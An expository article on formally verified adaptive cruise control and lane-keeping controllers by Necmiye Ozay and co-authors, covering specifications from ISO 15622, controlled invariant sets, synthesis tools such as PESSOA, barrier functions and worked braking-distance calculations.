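# Correct-by-construction adaptive cruise control and lane keeping: the work of Necmiye Ozay and her co-authors

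## What must adaptive cruise control guarantee, and why build the proof into the design?

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds the speed the driver has chosen, but slows the car to keep a safe gap behind a slower one. Carmakers have offered it since the mid-1990s. Many early versions switched off at low speed, while later ones can follow a car to a standstill and set off again. ACC is software that reads a radar and commands the engine and brakes, so a mistake in it can cause a crash. One line of research in control engineering tries to rule out such mistakes by computing the controller directly from a precisely written requirement. Engineers call the resulting controller correct by construction because it comes with a proof that it meets the requirement under stated assumptions.

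Necmiye Ozay is one of the main contributors to this work. Her University of Michigan staff page, *Necmiye Ozay*, lists her as Professor of Robotics and of Electrical and Computer Engineering, and as a Fellow of the IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional society, since 2025. She co-wrote the central paper, *Correct-By-Construction Adaptive Cruise Control* (2016), with Petter Nilsson, Jessy Grizzle, Yuxiao Chen and Huei Peng at Michigan; Omar Hussien, Ayca Balkan and Paulo Tabuada at UCLA; and Aaron Ames, then at Georgia Tech.

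Ozay became interested in proofs about software when she dealt with the aerospace industry during her postdoctoral work. Certification rules there require engineers to verify every piece of software on an aircraft, according to *Necmiye Ozay Advances Frontiers of Algorithm Design* (2019), a profile by the Automotive Research Center in Michigan. Teams that build autonomous vehicles have traditionally worked on each component separately and then joined the parts with "a leap of faith and a lot of testing".

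Joining the parts is harder still when the teams work for different companies. Nilsson, Hussien and colleagues (2014) start from this problem in *Preliminary Results on Correct-by-Construction Control Software Synthesis for Adaptive Cruise Control*, the forerunner of the 2016 paper. Different suppliers deliver the software for different functions, and the carmaker has to make it all work in one car. In the long term, they plan to give each module an assume-guarantee specification, which states what the module needs from its surroundings and what it delivers if it gets that. Engineers could then prove that the modules work together. In *CAREER*, the abstract of her National Science Foundation project for 2016 to 2021, Ozay describes the eventual goal as "plug and play" integration, where an engineer can replace or upgrade one subsystem and keep the guarantees for the whole system. ACC was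 the first module the team attempted.

### Testing, verification and synthesis

Carmakers certify control software mainly by testing it extensively. But however hard the test course, some algorithm will pass it and still make systematic mistakes elsewhere, the computer scientist André Platzer's research group argues in Symbolaris' *Toward a Driver's License Test for Robotic Cars*. Verification goes further by proving a theorem about an existing controller design. In *Adaptive Cruise Control*, Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011) proved in a formal logic that their model of ACC stays free of collisions for arbitrarily many cars on a highway, even as cars enter, leave and change lanes.

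In *Control for Composition*, a short position statement, Ozay (2013) criticized the usual practice of designing a controller by hand and checking it afterwards. She argued that model checking, an exhaustive automatic search through a system's possible behaviors, works only for simple systems, while random simulation works for complicated ones but can miss important bugs. She proposed synthesis instead, in which an algorithm computes the controller from the requirement and a model of the car. Her objection to model checking does not apply to theorem proving, which can handle very large systems but requires people to design the controller and find the key step of the proof themselves.

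A synthesized controller still needs testing. The proof is about a model and a formula, so Nilsson and colleagues would focus testing on whether the model resembles the real car and whether the formula captures what people want from ACC.

### The model of the car

The 2016 paper treats the car as a point mass m moving along a straight line at speed v. Newton's law gives

m · dv/dt = F_w − (f₀ + f₁v + f₂v²).

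F_w is the net force at the wheels from the engine and brakes, the only quantity the controller chooses. The bracketed expression is rolling and air resistance. With the paper's values, which come from a sedan in the commercial vehicle simulator CarSim, resistance slows a 1,370 kg car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) by about 0.26 m/s every second.

The controller has to meet its guarantees while keeping the wheel force between −0.3mg and 0.2mg, where g is gravitational acceleration. ACC can therefore brake at a little under 3 m/s², much less than a car's brakes can deliver in an emergency. The team set these limits for passenger comfort, in keeping with the view that ACC is a convenience and not an active safety system.

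When the radar detects a car in front, two more quantities enter the model, the gap h and the lead car's speed v_L:

dh/dt = v_L − v,  dv_L/dt = a_L.

The lead car's acceleration a_L is a disturbance, meaning that the controller cannot choose it or know it in advance. The model only limits it to between −0.97 and 0.65 m/s², and limits the lead car's speed to between 0 and 20 m/s. When no car is within the 200 m radar range, the gap stays at 200 m and only the controlled car's speed changes. The system switches between "lead car" and "no lead car" as other drivers change lanes, which they may do at any moment. In the earlier 2014 work, the lead car drove at a known, constant 12 m/s.

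Nilsson and colleagues think these bounds cover a wide variety of driving and are not very restrictive. That seems generous for the braking bound, a deceleration of 0.97 m/s², or about a tenth of g. Any lead driver who brakes firmly exceeds it, and then the proof no longer applies. But the bounds are inputs to the computation, so the team can recompute the controller for harsher ones.

### From the ISO standard to a formula

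The requirement comes from International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard 15622, *Intelligent transport systems*. The 2010 edition, which the team used, requires an active ACC to "maintain" either a clearance to the vehicle in front or the set speed, whichever requires the lower speed. It measures the clearance as a time gap, the distance divided by the car's own speed, and manufacturers may not let drivers select a gap below 0.8 s. Nilsson and colleagues call this the time headway, ω = h/v. In their main example, the minimum headway is 1 s, the desired headway is 1.4 s and the desired speed is 25 m/s.

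ACC then has two modes. It is in set speed mode when the gap is at least the desired speed times the desired headway, here 25 × 1.4 = 35 m, and in time gap mode when the gap is shorter. The team writes the requirement in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about how things unfold over time. The symbol □ means "always", ◇ "eventually", ∧ "and", and ⇒ "if … then". For each mode i (1 for set speed, 2 for time gap), M_i stands for being in the mode, S_i for its safety condition and G_i for its target, while S_U stands for the limits on the wheel force:

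ψ = □S_U ∧ □[(M₁ ⇒ S₁) ∧ (□M₁ ⇒ ◇□G₁)] ∧ □[(M₂ ⇒ S₂) ∧ (□M₂ ⇒ ◇□G₂)].

Read aloud, the clauses are these:

- □S_U: at all times, the wheel force stays between −0.3mg and 0.2mg.
- □(M₂ ⇒ S₂): at all times, if the car is in time gap mode, its time headway is at least 1 s.
- □(M₁ ⇒ S₁): at all times, if the car is in set speed mode, it meets that mode's safety condition.
- □(□M_i ⇒ ◇□G_i): at all times, if the car remains in one mode from then on, it eventually reaches that mode's target and stays there.

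The third clause adds little, because a gap of 35 m already gives a headway of one second at 35 m/s, the highest speed in the model. (The paper's printed definition of S₁ requires the gap to equal the radar's maximum, which would forbid a lead car 100 m ahead. This looks like a slip, because the set of safe starting states computed later in the paper includes such cases.) The fourth clause is weaker than it may seem, since it does not require a car that switches between the modes forever to meet any target. The team points out that the standard does not cover that case either.

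The word "maintain" is ambiguous. It can mean "do not exceed", which requires v ≤ 25 m/s in set speed mode and a headway of at least 1.4 s in time gap mode. ISO's note that the set speed is the maximum desired speed favors this reading, but a car that brakes to a halt and never moves again would satisfy it. "Maintain" can also mean "stay close to", which requires the speed to settle within 1 m/s of the desired value or, behind another car, within 1 m/s of the speed that gives a headway of 1.4 s. This reading rules out the stopped car and keeps the gap from growing so wide that other drivers are tempted to cut in. Nilsson and colleagues synthesized controllers for each reading.

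The formal version is stricter than the ISO standard in places. ISO's 0.8 s minimum applies to the headway setting in steady driving, whereas the formula imposes its minimum at every sampled moment. The standard does not require ACC to respond to stationary targets, but the model allows the lead car's speed to be zero. ISO has since withdrawn the 2010 edition. A draft fourth edition of *Intelligent transport systems*, meant to replace the 2018 edition, still does not require ACC to react to stationary or slow-moving objects.

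### Why a safe gap can still be too short

The safe set contains all states of the car and its surroundings that satisfy the safety requirement at a given moment. A car in this set may still violate the requirement a moment later, as a simplified calculation without drag illustrates.

Suppose the car drives at 25 m/s and the lead car at 10 m/s, with a gap of 30 m. The headway is 30/25 = 1.2 s, so the one-second rule holds. Now let the car brake at once with everything ACC may use, 0.3g = 0.3 × 9.82 = 2.946 m/s². No other choice could do better, because a lower speed both preserves the gap and reduces the gap that the rule demands. If the lead car holds its speed and the initial gap is h₀, then after t seconds

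v(t) = 25 − 2.946t,

h(t) = h₀ − 15t + 1.473t².

The rule requires h to be at least v times one second. The margin by which the car satisfies it, in meters, is

h(t) − v(t) = h₀ − 25 − 12.054t + 1.473t².

This margin is smallest at t = 12.054/2.946 ≈ 4.09 s, where it equals

h₀ − 25 − 12.054²/(2 × 2.946) ≈ h₀ − 49.7.

The car therefore needs an initial gap of about 49.7 m. If it starts from 30 m, it breaks the one-second rule after 0.44 s of full braking and hits the lead car after about 2.7 s.

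A lead car that brakes makes matters worse. At 0.97 m/s² it takes a further 0.485t² off the gap, which leaves a margin of

h₀ − 25 − 12.054t + 0.988t².

The low point now comes at about 6.1 s, with both cars still moving, and the margin there is

h₀ − 25 − 12.054²/(4 × 0.988) ≈ h₀ − 61.8.

So the car needs about 61.8 m. For own speed v₀, minimum headway ω, own braking b and lead-car braking c, the same steps give

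h₀ ≥ ωv₀ + (v₀ − v_L − ωb)² / (2(b − c)),

as long as v₀ − v_L exceeds ωb, b exceeds c and the lead car has not stopped before the low point. Drag would help the car to slow down and shorten these distances a little. The extra 12 m is the price of moving from the constant lead speed of the 2014 paper to the braking lead car of 2016.

A controlled invariant set is a part of the safe set where, from every state, some allowed input keeps the system inside the set, whatever the permitted disturbance. In the example, a gap of 30 m lies in the safe set but outside any controlled invariant set. A gap of 55 m would be enough if the lead car were sure to hold its speed, but it is too short if the lead car may brake. Engineers still design ACC for the lead car's most extreme behavior. *Safe Adaptive-Sampling Control via Robust M-Step Hold Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses two cases, a lead car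 that brakes fully down to its minimum speed and one that accelerates fully to its maximum, because a controller that can handle both can handle everything in between.

How much "safe now" differs from "can stay safe" depends on what the controller can command. Panja and Platzer (2026), in *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance*, also use ACC as their example and ask whether a safe input exists before anyone builds a controller. In their model the controller sets the car's speed directly and can bring it to zero instantly, so every state with a sufficient distance can stay safe. A real car has momentum, so a controller that can command only a limited force, as in the 2016 model, has to start braking well before the car would break the rule.

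### Cut-ins and the controller domain

A slow driver changing lanes could easily create the 30 m gap. If a car at 10 m/s moves in 30 m ahead of one at 25 m/s, no software can keep the one-second headway with the braking available to ACC. No controller can therefore guarantee safety after every cut-in. Nilsson and colleagues instead seek a controller together with a controller domain D, a set of combinations of own speed, gap and lead-car speed from which the controller guarantees the whole formula ψ, including its targets. When a lead car appears, the guarantee holds only if the resulting state is in D. A larger domain covers more cut-ins, so the team tries to make D as large as possible in both of its methods, though neither is sure to find the largest one.

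The team also assumes that the radar range never holds more than one lead car, so that one lead car cannot replace another. This is false on a busy road, and under the standard, ACC should choose among several vehicles in front. The team makes the assumption because, if new cars kept cutting in forever, each could reset the gap before the ACC car settled at its desired headway. The ACC car would then stay in time gap mode without ever reaching the target, and the fourth clause of the formula would fail even though the car was always safe.

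Nilsson and colleagues give several ways to relax the assumption. The controller remains correct if the lead car changes only finitely many times and each new one appears at a state inside D, because the controlled car then has unlimited time after the last change to reach the desired headway. It also remains correct with infinitely many changes if every new lead car appears already at the desired headway. Alternatively, the engineer can weaken the formula to require the controlled car to reach and hold the desired headway only until the next change of lead car. All of these options leave the restriction on dangerous cut-ins unchanged.

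When a cut-in lands outside D, ACC should alert the driver and hand back control, possibly with automatic emergency braking. In the 30 m example, a steady deceleration of 15²/(2 × 30) = 3.75 m/s² would be just enough to avoid hitting a lead car that holds its speed. ACC is not allowed to brake that hard, but ordinary brakes easily can. Because the team computes D explicitly, the software can check at each moment whether the state is inside D, and an emergency system can take over as soon as it is not.

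## How do the two methods compute a controller that keeps the guarantee?

Both methods start with all the states that satisfy the requirement now and repeatedly discard those from which the controller cannot guarantee satisfying it later. The remaining states form the winning set, which is the controller domain. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018) describes such a computation as a game between the control input and the disturbance, here the wheel force and the lead car's acceleration. One method stores the sets of states as geometric shapes, and the other as lists of grid points.

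### Polyhedral controlled invariant sets

A polyhedron is a region with flat faces, which a computer can store as a list of linear inequalities. The computations need a linear model of the car, and the only nonlinear term in the 2016 model is the air resistance f₂v². Nilsson and colleagues therefore replace the drag curve with its tangent at a nominal speed v̄. At any other speed v, the tangent underestimates the drag by exactly f₂(v − v̄)². If the linear model calls for a force F̄, the real car applies

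F_w = F̄ + f₂(v − v̄)².

The extra force cancels the missing drag, so the car's speed follows the linear model exactly. The corrected force must still not exceed 0.2mg, so the team lowers the upper limit on F̄ to 0.2mg − γ, where γ is the largest correction at any speed in the model. The braking limit can stay at −0.3mg because the correction never makes the car brake harder. The nonlinear model can therefore do anything the linear model can do within these limits, so a proof about the linear model also holds for the nonlinear model.

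With v̄ at 17.5 m/s, the middle of the speed range, γ is 0.4342 × 17.5² ≈ 133 N, only about 5% of the 2,691 N that ACC may use to accelerate.

The basic operation is the one-step predecessor set. Time advances in steps of 0.5 s, and for any set X of states,

Pre(X) is the set of all states from which some allowed force brings the car into X one step later, for every permitted acceleration of the lead car.

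To compute Pre(X), the software sets up the inequalities that a state and a force must satisfy for the next state to lie in X. Because the model is linear, it needs to check only the lead car's hardest braking and strongest acceleration. The valid combinations form a polyhedron in four dimensions: own speed, gap, lead-car speed and force. Projecting this polyhedron onto the first three dimensions gives Pre(X), the set of states for which a valid force exists.

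Starting from the safe set S, the software then repeats

X₀ = S,  X_{k+1} = S ∩ Pre(X_k).

The set X_k contains the states from which the car can stay safe for k more steps. In the earlier example, the car drives at 25 m/s behind a lead car at 10 m/s that may brake at 0.97 m/s². If drag is ignored, the first round removes the state with a 30 m gap, because the car would break the one-second rule within half a second even under full braking. The sixth round removes the state with a 50 m gap, because the car would break the rule between 2.5 and 3 seconds later. Once a round removes nothing, every remaining state has a force that keeps the car among the remaining states. These states form the largest controlled invariant set inside S.

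The iteration may never stop. In a small example from Rungger and Tabuada (2016), *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*, the lower bound on one variable rises from 26 to 26⅓, then to 26⁴⁄₉, and approaches 26.5 without reaching it. Stopping early doesn't solve the problem, because the unfinished set is still slightly too large and in general not invariant. Rungger and Tabuada instead compute with a slightly larger disturbance than the real one. The iteration then always stops, and the result is invariant for the real disturbance, though it may be somewhat smaller than the largest possible set. In their 2014 paper, Nilsson and colleagues also tried growing the set from the inside, starting from a small invariant set such as an equilibrium. Every intermediate set is then invariant, so the engineer can stop at any time.

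The ACC formula also demands that a car which remains in one mode eventually reaches that mode's target. This takes two operators built from Pre. Inv(X) is the result of the elimination above, the part of X in which the car can stay forever. Rch_S(X) collects the states from which the car can reach X in finite time without leaving S. For set speed mode, the team updates a candidate set C₁ by

C₁ ← M₁ ∩ Rch_{S₁}( Inv(G₁ ∩ (C₁ ∪ C₂)) ∪ C₂ ),

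and does the same for C₂, the candidate set for time gap mode, with the indices swapped. In words, a state stays in C₁ if the car can safely get to a place where it can hold the target G₁ forever, or else cross into C₂, where the other mode's strategy takes over. The iteration starts with C₁ = M₁ and C₂ = M₂, and the two final sets together form the controller domain D. A union of polyhedra can have dents, which makes it awkward to compute with, so the software sometimes replaces a set with a simpler one inside it. That can cost some of the domain but does not break the proof.

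As the car drives, the controller finds which polyhedra contain the current state and turns them into linear limits on the force. A quadratic program, an optimization with a quadratic cost and linear constraints, then picks the force with the lowest cost within those limits. The designer sets the weights in the cost, for example on deviations from the desired speed. The program always has a solution when the state is inside D. When no lead car is in range, a simple cruise controller runs instead.

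### The PESSOA toolbox

PESSOA is a MATLAB toolbox that Tabuada and two colleagues published in 2010. It replaces the continuous system with an abstraction, a finite model that a computer can search completely. For ACC, Nilsson and colleagues laid a grid with a spacing of 0.5 over both speeds (in m/s) and the gap (in meters), and another with a spacing of 0.3 over the inputs. A simple count gives 71 × 401 × 41 points for the first grid, or about 1.2 million states. Balkan, Vardi and Tabuada (2015), in *Mode-Target Games*, report over 1.5 million for a nearly identical ACC problem.

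For each grid point and each force, the software must compute where the car may be half a second later. The real car is rarely exactly on a grid point, so one simulated trajectory is not enough. PESSOA uses a construction from *Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems without stability assumptions* (Zamani, Pola and colleagues, 2010), which bounds how far two trajectories that start close together can drift apart in one step. The abstraction then includes a transition to every grid point within that distance of the simulated endpoint. Some of these transitions may be spurious, meaning the real car could never make them, but no real transition is missing. A controller that works for every transition in the abstraction therefore also works for the real system, up to the grid error.

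To allow for that error, the team shrinks the mode, target and safe sets by 0.5 in every direction. On the grid, the rule h ≥ v (a headway of one second) becomes h ≥ v + 1, because the true gap may be half a meter shorter than the grid value and the true speed half a meter per second higher. At 25 m/s, the controller must keep a gap of 26 m instead of 25 m.

PESSOA first handles safety. It runs the same elimination as the polyhedral method, with grid points in place of polyhedra, and must finish because the number of points is finite. For each surviving state it records all the safe forces, and it deletes the others from the model. On what remains, it solves the mode-target part of the formula. The algorithm starts with Z as the set of all states and repeats three steps:

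- For each mode, find the states where the car can stay in both the mode and its target forever, and the states outside the mode from which it can move into Z.
- Add all states from which the controller can force the car into one of those.
- Keep only the states that pass for both modes, call them Z, and start again until Z no longer changes.

Balkan and colleagues proved this algorithm correct. For LTL formulas in general, the effort of synthesis grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but for mode-target formulas it grows at most with the square of the number of states. The formula imposes no requirement if the mode keeps changing. They also explain why a controller still cannot ignore a mode that is about to end. It has no information about future modes, so it must steer the system toward the current target in case the mode lasts.

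The finished controller is a large table of the permitted forces for each state. PESSOA stores the table compactly as an ordered binary decision diagram, and the car looks up its state at every sample. In the 2014 version, a look-up took less than a hundredth of the sampling time.

### Computing times and trade-offs

The team ran both methods on a 3.4 GHz iMac. The 2014 problem had two state variables because the lead car's speed was constant, and the 2016 problem had three.

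| Problem | Polyhedral sets | PESSOA |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, two states | 0.015 s for the invariant set, 0.02 s for the reachability steps | 56.1 s |
| 2016, three states | 1 min 50 s | 70 h for the abstraction, 5 min for safety, 18 h for the mode-target part |

In 2016, PESSOA took nearly 2,900 times as long as the polyhedral method. Both methods slowed down by a factor of several thousand between the two papers, but the formula and the radar range also changed, so the extra variable may not explain all of the slowdown. Adding steering or a second lead car to the same model could make the computation much slower still.

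The long computation also makes changes slow. If the engineer alters the model of the car or the lead car's limits, PESSOA has to rebuild the abstraction, which is the slowest step, whereas the polyhedral method only has to be run again.

PESSOA has its own advantages. Its algorithms always terminate, and it works directly on nonlinear dynamics, while the polyhedral method needs a linear model and a bound on the error. This difference hardly matters for ACC. In 2014 the two controller domains were of comparable size, so Nilsson and colleagues concluded that little was lost by linearizing. The difference would matter more for a strongly nonlinear system. PESSOA also accepts target and safe sets of any shape, whereas non-convex sets (those with dents or holes) quickly make the polyhedral computations hard.

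The polyhedral method is better for ride comfort because its quadratic program can weigh one safe force against another. PESSOA cannot include such preferences in the synthesis. But for the polyhedral controller, Nilsson and colleagues proved only the "do not exceed" reading of the ISO standard, not the reading that requires staying close to the desired speed. They used suitable weights to favor the desired speed, but the program can override that preference. With PESSOA, they synthesized controllers for both readings. The "do not exceed" version permitted more forces in most states, though not in all.

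Much of PESSOA's difficulty comes from spurious transitions, which Ozay worked on reducing. Li, Liu and Ozay (2015), in *Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins via local reachable set over-approximation*, linearize the dynamics around each grid point and track the error, instead of using one bound for the whole system. In a pendulum example, one state-input pair had 4 possible successors with their method and 49 with the global bound. The global bound made the abstraction so loose that they could not find any controller with it.

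### What a harsher lead car costs

The controller domain, the set of starting states from which the guarantee holds, gets smaller when the guarantee must cover more behavior by the lead car. It shrank visibly when Nilsson and colleagues reran the polyhedral method with a lead car that could brake at 3 m/s² instead of 0.97, accelerate at 2 m/s² instead of 0.65 and drive at up to 35 m/s instead of 20.

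The braking example gives a sense of the scale. The lead car now brakes from 10 m/s to a halt in 3.3 s and covers 16.7 m. The ACC car brakes from 25 m/s at 2.946 m/s², so it is still moving long after the lead car has stopped. Its margin over the one-second rule is smallest when its speed has fallen to 2.946 m/s, and by then it has covered

(25² − 2.946²)/(2 × 2.946) ≈ 104.6 m.

At that moment the rule still requires a gap of 2.9 m, so the starting gap must be at least 104.6 + 2.9 − 16.7 ≈ 90.9 m, compared with 61.8 m under the milder assumption.

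The harsher assumption hardly affects steady following. If both cars drive at 25 m/s, a gap of 25 m is enough even when the lead car brakes at 3 m/s², provided the ACC car reacts at once. The assumption mostly rules out situations where the ACC car closes in fast on a slower one, including many cut-ins, and in those it has to warn the driver or use emergency braking more often. I still think the 3 m/s² guarantee is more useful, because real drivers do brake that hard.

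### Supervising an existing controller

A carmaker that already has an ACC controller may not want to replace it. Nilsson and colleagues show how to put a supervisor around it, a safety layer that changes a command only when necessary. Let Ψ(t, x) be the force that the existing controller requests in state x, P(x) the set of forces that the synthesized controller permits there, and g(x, u) the rate at which the state changes under force u. The supervisor applies

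F_w = the force u in P(x) that minimizes ‖g(x, u) − g(x, Ψ(t, x))‖.

In the ACC model, the force directly affects only the car's own acceleration, so the formula gives the permitted force closest to the requested one. If the requested force is permitted, the supervisor passes it on unchanged. The supervisor enforces only the force limits and the minimum headway and leaves the targets to the existing controller, so PESSOA's 18-hour mode-target step is unnecessary.

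The team tested the idea in simulation on a deliberately naive controller,

Ψ = F_r(v) − k(v − min(v_des, h/ω_des)),

where F_r(v) is the drag and the gain k is 500. It cancels the drag and then pushes or brakes in proportion to the speed error. The formula does not contain the lead car's speed at all. At 25 m/s with a gap of 30 m, it slows the car by only 1.3 m/s², whether the car ahead is pulling away or standing still. When the car is more than about 5 m/s too slow, it requests more than the permitted 0.2mg.

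On its own, this controller broke both the force limits and the headway rule, but it satisfied both with either synthesized supervisor. The supervisor took over in the critical phase after a cut-in and later handed control back. With PESSOA, control switched back and forth between the supervisor and the original controller from 14 s to 20 s into the run. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* points out that this kind of supervision works even for a controller that tests have already shown to be unsafe.

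### Violations between samples, delay and noise

The guarantee applies to the state at each sample, every half second. Nilsson and colleagues acknowledge that "small" violations may occur between samples. If the force is constant between samples and the lead car respects its limits, the gap can fall short of the headway rule by at most about 12 cm. The team says that shrinking the safe and target sets by a suitable margin would extend the guarantee to every moment.

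The 2016 controllers also assume that measurements arrive instantly and without error. Ignoring delay is more serious than ignoring measurement error when the car is closing in fast. In the braking example with the milder lead car, a 0.1 s delay before the brakes act would raise the necessary gap from 61.8 m to about 64 m. Nilsson and colleagues left out delay and sensor noise for simplicity, and say both methods could include them using ideas from a 2014 paper by Jun Liu and Ozay.

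Li and colleagues developed those ideas further for grid abstractions. Their abstraction has three margins. The first requires the safety condition to hold throughout a neighborhood of each grid point, large enough to contain the system's movement until the next sample. The second enlarges the set of possible starting states to cover movement during the delay, and the third enlarges the set of possible successors to cover measurement error. They proved that a controller synthesized with large enough margins satisfies the formula at all times, despite the delay and the error. They applied the method to a cruise control and to the pendulum. Each margin adds transitions that the controller has to handle, so synthesis becomes harder and may fail.

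## How was the approach extended to lane keeping?

Lane keeping steers the car so that it stays inside its lane. The requirement is as simple as the headway rule, but a car responds to steering in a more complicated way than to its engine and brakes, and the usual model needs four states:

- y, the car's offset from the center of the lane
- s, its lateral velocity, the speed at which it slips sideways
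- θ, its yaw-angle error, the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the road
- r, its yaw rate, the speed at which it turns

The controller chooses the steering angle δ of the front wheels. The curvature of the road is the disturbance. It enters the model as d = v/R, the yaw rate that a car at speed v needs to follow a curve of radius R. Xu, Grizzle and colleagues (2016), in *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control*, use the equations

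dy/dt = s + vθ,

ds/dt = −(C_f + C_r)/(mv) · s + [(bC_r − aC_f)/(mv) − v] · r + (C_f/m) · δ,

dθ/dt = r − d,

dr/dt = (bC_r − aC_f)/(I_z v) · s − (a²C_f + b²C_r)/(I_z v) · r + (aC_f/I_z) · δ.

Here m is the car's mass, I_z its resistance to turning, and a and b the distances from its center of mass to the front and rear axles. C_f and C_r measure how strongly the front and rear tires push sideways when they slip. Ozay's later lane-keeping papers use the same model at a fixed speed of 30 m/s.

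A car 2 m wide in a lane 3.8 m wide has (3.8 − 2)/2 = 0.9 m to spare on each side, so Xu and colleagues and Ozay's group both require the offset of the car's center to stay between −0.9 and 0.9 m. At the largest yaw-angle error they allow, 0.05 rad (about 3°), a bumper 2 m ahead of the center sits a further 10 cm to the side and could cross the line. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) calculates its limit the same way, getting 0.75 m for a 2 m car in a 3.5 m lane, but applies it at two points one car length apart.

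As with ACC, a car can be safe now but unable to stay safe. At 30 m/s, a yaw-angle error of 0.05 rad moves the car sideways at 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 m/s. If its offset is already 0.85 m, it has 5 cm left before it reaches the limit. Stopping the drift in that distance requires a lateral acceleration of 1.5²/(2 × 0.05) = 22.5 m/s², which is more than twice the acceleration of gravity and far more than ordinary tires can provide.

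### Running both controllers at once

Drivers can switch on ACC and lane keeping together, and separate proofs for the two controllers do not cover that case. The speed that ACC controls appears in all four steering equations (in the third through d = v/R). When the car turns, its forward acceleration also changes with the product of lateral velocity and yaw rate, s·r.

A single controlled invariant set for all seven states, four for steering and three for ACC, is possible in principle but hard to compute. PESSOA's grid for ACC alone had about 1.2 million points, and adding the four steering states with only 20 grid values each would bring it to about 190 billion. The polyhedral method is also hard to apply, because the joint model multiplies speed by yaw-angle error, which makes it nonlinear.

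Nilsson and Ozay looked for separable controlled invariant sets, which replace the joint set with one small set per subsystem. Each set must stay invariant whatever the other subsystem does inside its own set. Smith, Nilsson and Ozay (2016) applied this idea to adaptive cruise control and lane keeping in *Interdependence quantification for compositional control synthesis with an application in vehicle safety systems*. They model each subsystem as linear with a parameter that varies within known bounds, such as the speed in the steering equations. A contract fixes the bounds on the variables that couple the two subsystems, and an iterative algorithm then computes a set for each subsystem that respects the contract.

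Xu and colleagues also use a contract. With the numbers from their simulation, it looks like this:

| Controller | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | Speed between 15 and 30 m/s; road yaw rate d at most 0.1 rad/s | Offset at most 0.9 m, lateral velocity at most 1 m/s, yaw-angle error at most 0.05 rad, yaw rate at most 0.3 rad/s |
| ACC | s·r at most 0.3 m/s²; lead car brakes at no more than 0.25g | Speed between 15 and 30 m/s; gap of at least 1.8 s times own speed, plus 0.1 m |

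The two guarantees can depend on each other without making the proof circular because both controllers start within their limits and neither can be the first to break them. Up to the moment of a first violation, the other controller would still be within its limits, and the proof shows that the violation cannot occur under that condition.

The contract reduces the braking that ACC can rely on. The brakes are limited to 0.25g, or 2.45 m/s². Drag adds at least 0.10 m/s² at these speeds, but steering may take away 0.30 m/s², so the design can count on only about 2.25 m/s². The speed range is a bigger restriction. If the lead car drove very slowly, ACC could not maintain both the minimum speed and the gap, so Xu and colleagues consider only lead cars that drive at 15 m/s or more. The combined guarantee therefore applies to flowing highway traffic but not to traffic jams, whereas the 2016 ACC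 controllers on their own allow the lead car to stop.

### Control barrier functions

Ozay is not an author of the paper by Xu, Grizzle, Tabuada and Ames, which appeared in a journal in 2018. Instead of polyhedra or grids, it uses control barrier functions. Such a function B(x) is positive inside a safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. In every state of the region, some allowed input must achieve

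dB/dt ≥ −γB,

where γ is a positive constant, set to 2 in the simulation. Far from the edge, B is large and may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and on the edge it may not fall at all. It follows that B(t) ≥ B(0)·e^(−γt), so B never becomes negative and the car never leaves the region.

B has to take into account the other three states as well as the distance to the lane edge, and it has to become small early enough for the car to turn back. Steering does not appear in the equation for dy/dt, so if B were only the distance to the edge, no steering angle could immediately enforce the condition.

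Once B is known, the rest is easy. Steering enters the rate of change linearly, so dB/dt = p + qδ, where p and q follow from the current state, speed and road. A quadratic program then chooses the steering angle δ that

minimizes (δ − δ₀)² subject to p + qδ ≥ −γB,

where δ₀ is the angle requested by an ordinary lane-keeping controller. If δ₀ satisfies the inequality, the car uses it. Otherwise the answer is δ = −(p + γB)/q. This is the supervisor idea again, and with such a simple formula it needs hardly more computing power than a classic controller. A similar program chooses the wheel force for ACC.

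Finding B is the hard part. Xu and colleagues search for a polynomial that satisfies several inequalities, for example that B is negative wherever the offset exceeds 0.9 m. They prove the inequalities by writing polynomials as sums of squares, which can never be negative and which a computer can search for efficiently. One inequality multiplies two unknowns, B and a steering law that keeps the car in the region, so the algorithm alternates between them:

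- It starts with a standard linear steering law and a small region around the center of the lane.
- It holds B fixed and looks for a better steering law.
- It holds the steering law fixed and looks for a B with a larger region, then returns to the previous step.

The region never shrinks, so the engineer can stop after any round and still have a valid barrier. The steering law serves only to prove that a safe input exists, and the car never uses it. For ACC, the same search led to needlessly long following distances, so Xu and colleagues derived the ACC barrier from the physics of braking. Its minimum gap grows when the car is closing in on the one ahead.

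Unlike the polyhedral controller's proof, the barrier's proof also covers the time between samples, provided the controller updates continuously. But the polynomial region may be smaller than the maximal controlled invariant set, and where it is, the supervisor interferes earlier than it has to.

Xu and colleagues tested both controllers together in CarSim on a curved road, using a car model with 16 degrees of freedom. The car started at 18 m/s, 65 m behind a lead car travelling at 17 m/s, and its target speed was 22 m/s. It could brake at 0.25g and steer by at most 0.06 rad, about 3.4°. The road's curvature jumped three times, and the car stayed within every limit. The proof does not cover this more detailed model, so the simulation tests whether the simple models are good enough, but it is only one run. The design also ignores sensor errors. Still, it comes close to the "plug and play"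 goal, because two suppliers could build the controllers separately as long as the carmaker gives both the right contract.

### Steering delay and a view of the road ahead

When Ozay's group put such controllers on real vehicles, they noticed that the car's communication network or actuators delayed the commands. In *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, Liu, Yang and Ozay (2020) include this delay in the computation. They also add preview, meaning advance knowledge of the road's curvature from a forward-looking camera or a map.

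Steering delay and curvature preview both make the problem larger. With a delay of ten steps, the car still has ten earlier steering commands to carry out, and each becomes an extra state. Eight steps of preview add eight more states, one for each known value of the road's curvature. The lane-keeping model grows from 4 to 4 + 10 + 8 = 22 states, far too many for the usual elimination.

Liu and colleagues avoid computing in the large state space by controlling a predicted state instead. The pending commands and the visible stretch of road determine where the car will be when a new command takes effect, apart from an error due to the road not yet visible. This predicted state has only four components and obeys a linear model without delay. The software shrinks the safe set by the largest possible prediction error, computes the maximal controlled invariant set for the predicted state, and translates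 it back into linear inequalities on all 22 states. They proved that the result is the maximal controlled invariant set for the full system. The computation took 249 s for lane keeping. In a toy problem with one original state, 20 steps of delay and 16 of preview, the method took 3 s and the direct computation took 27 minutes.

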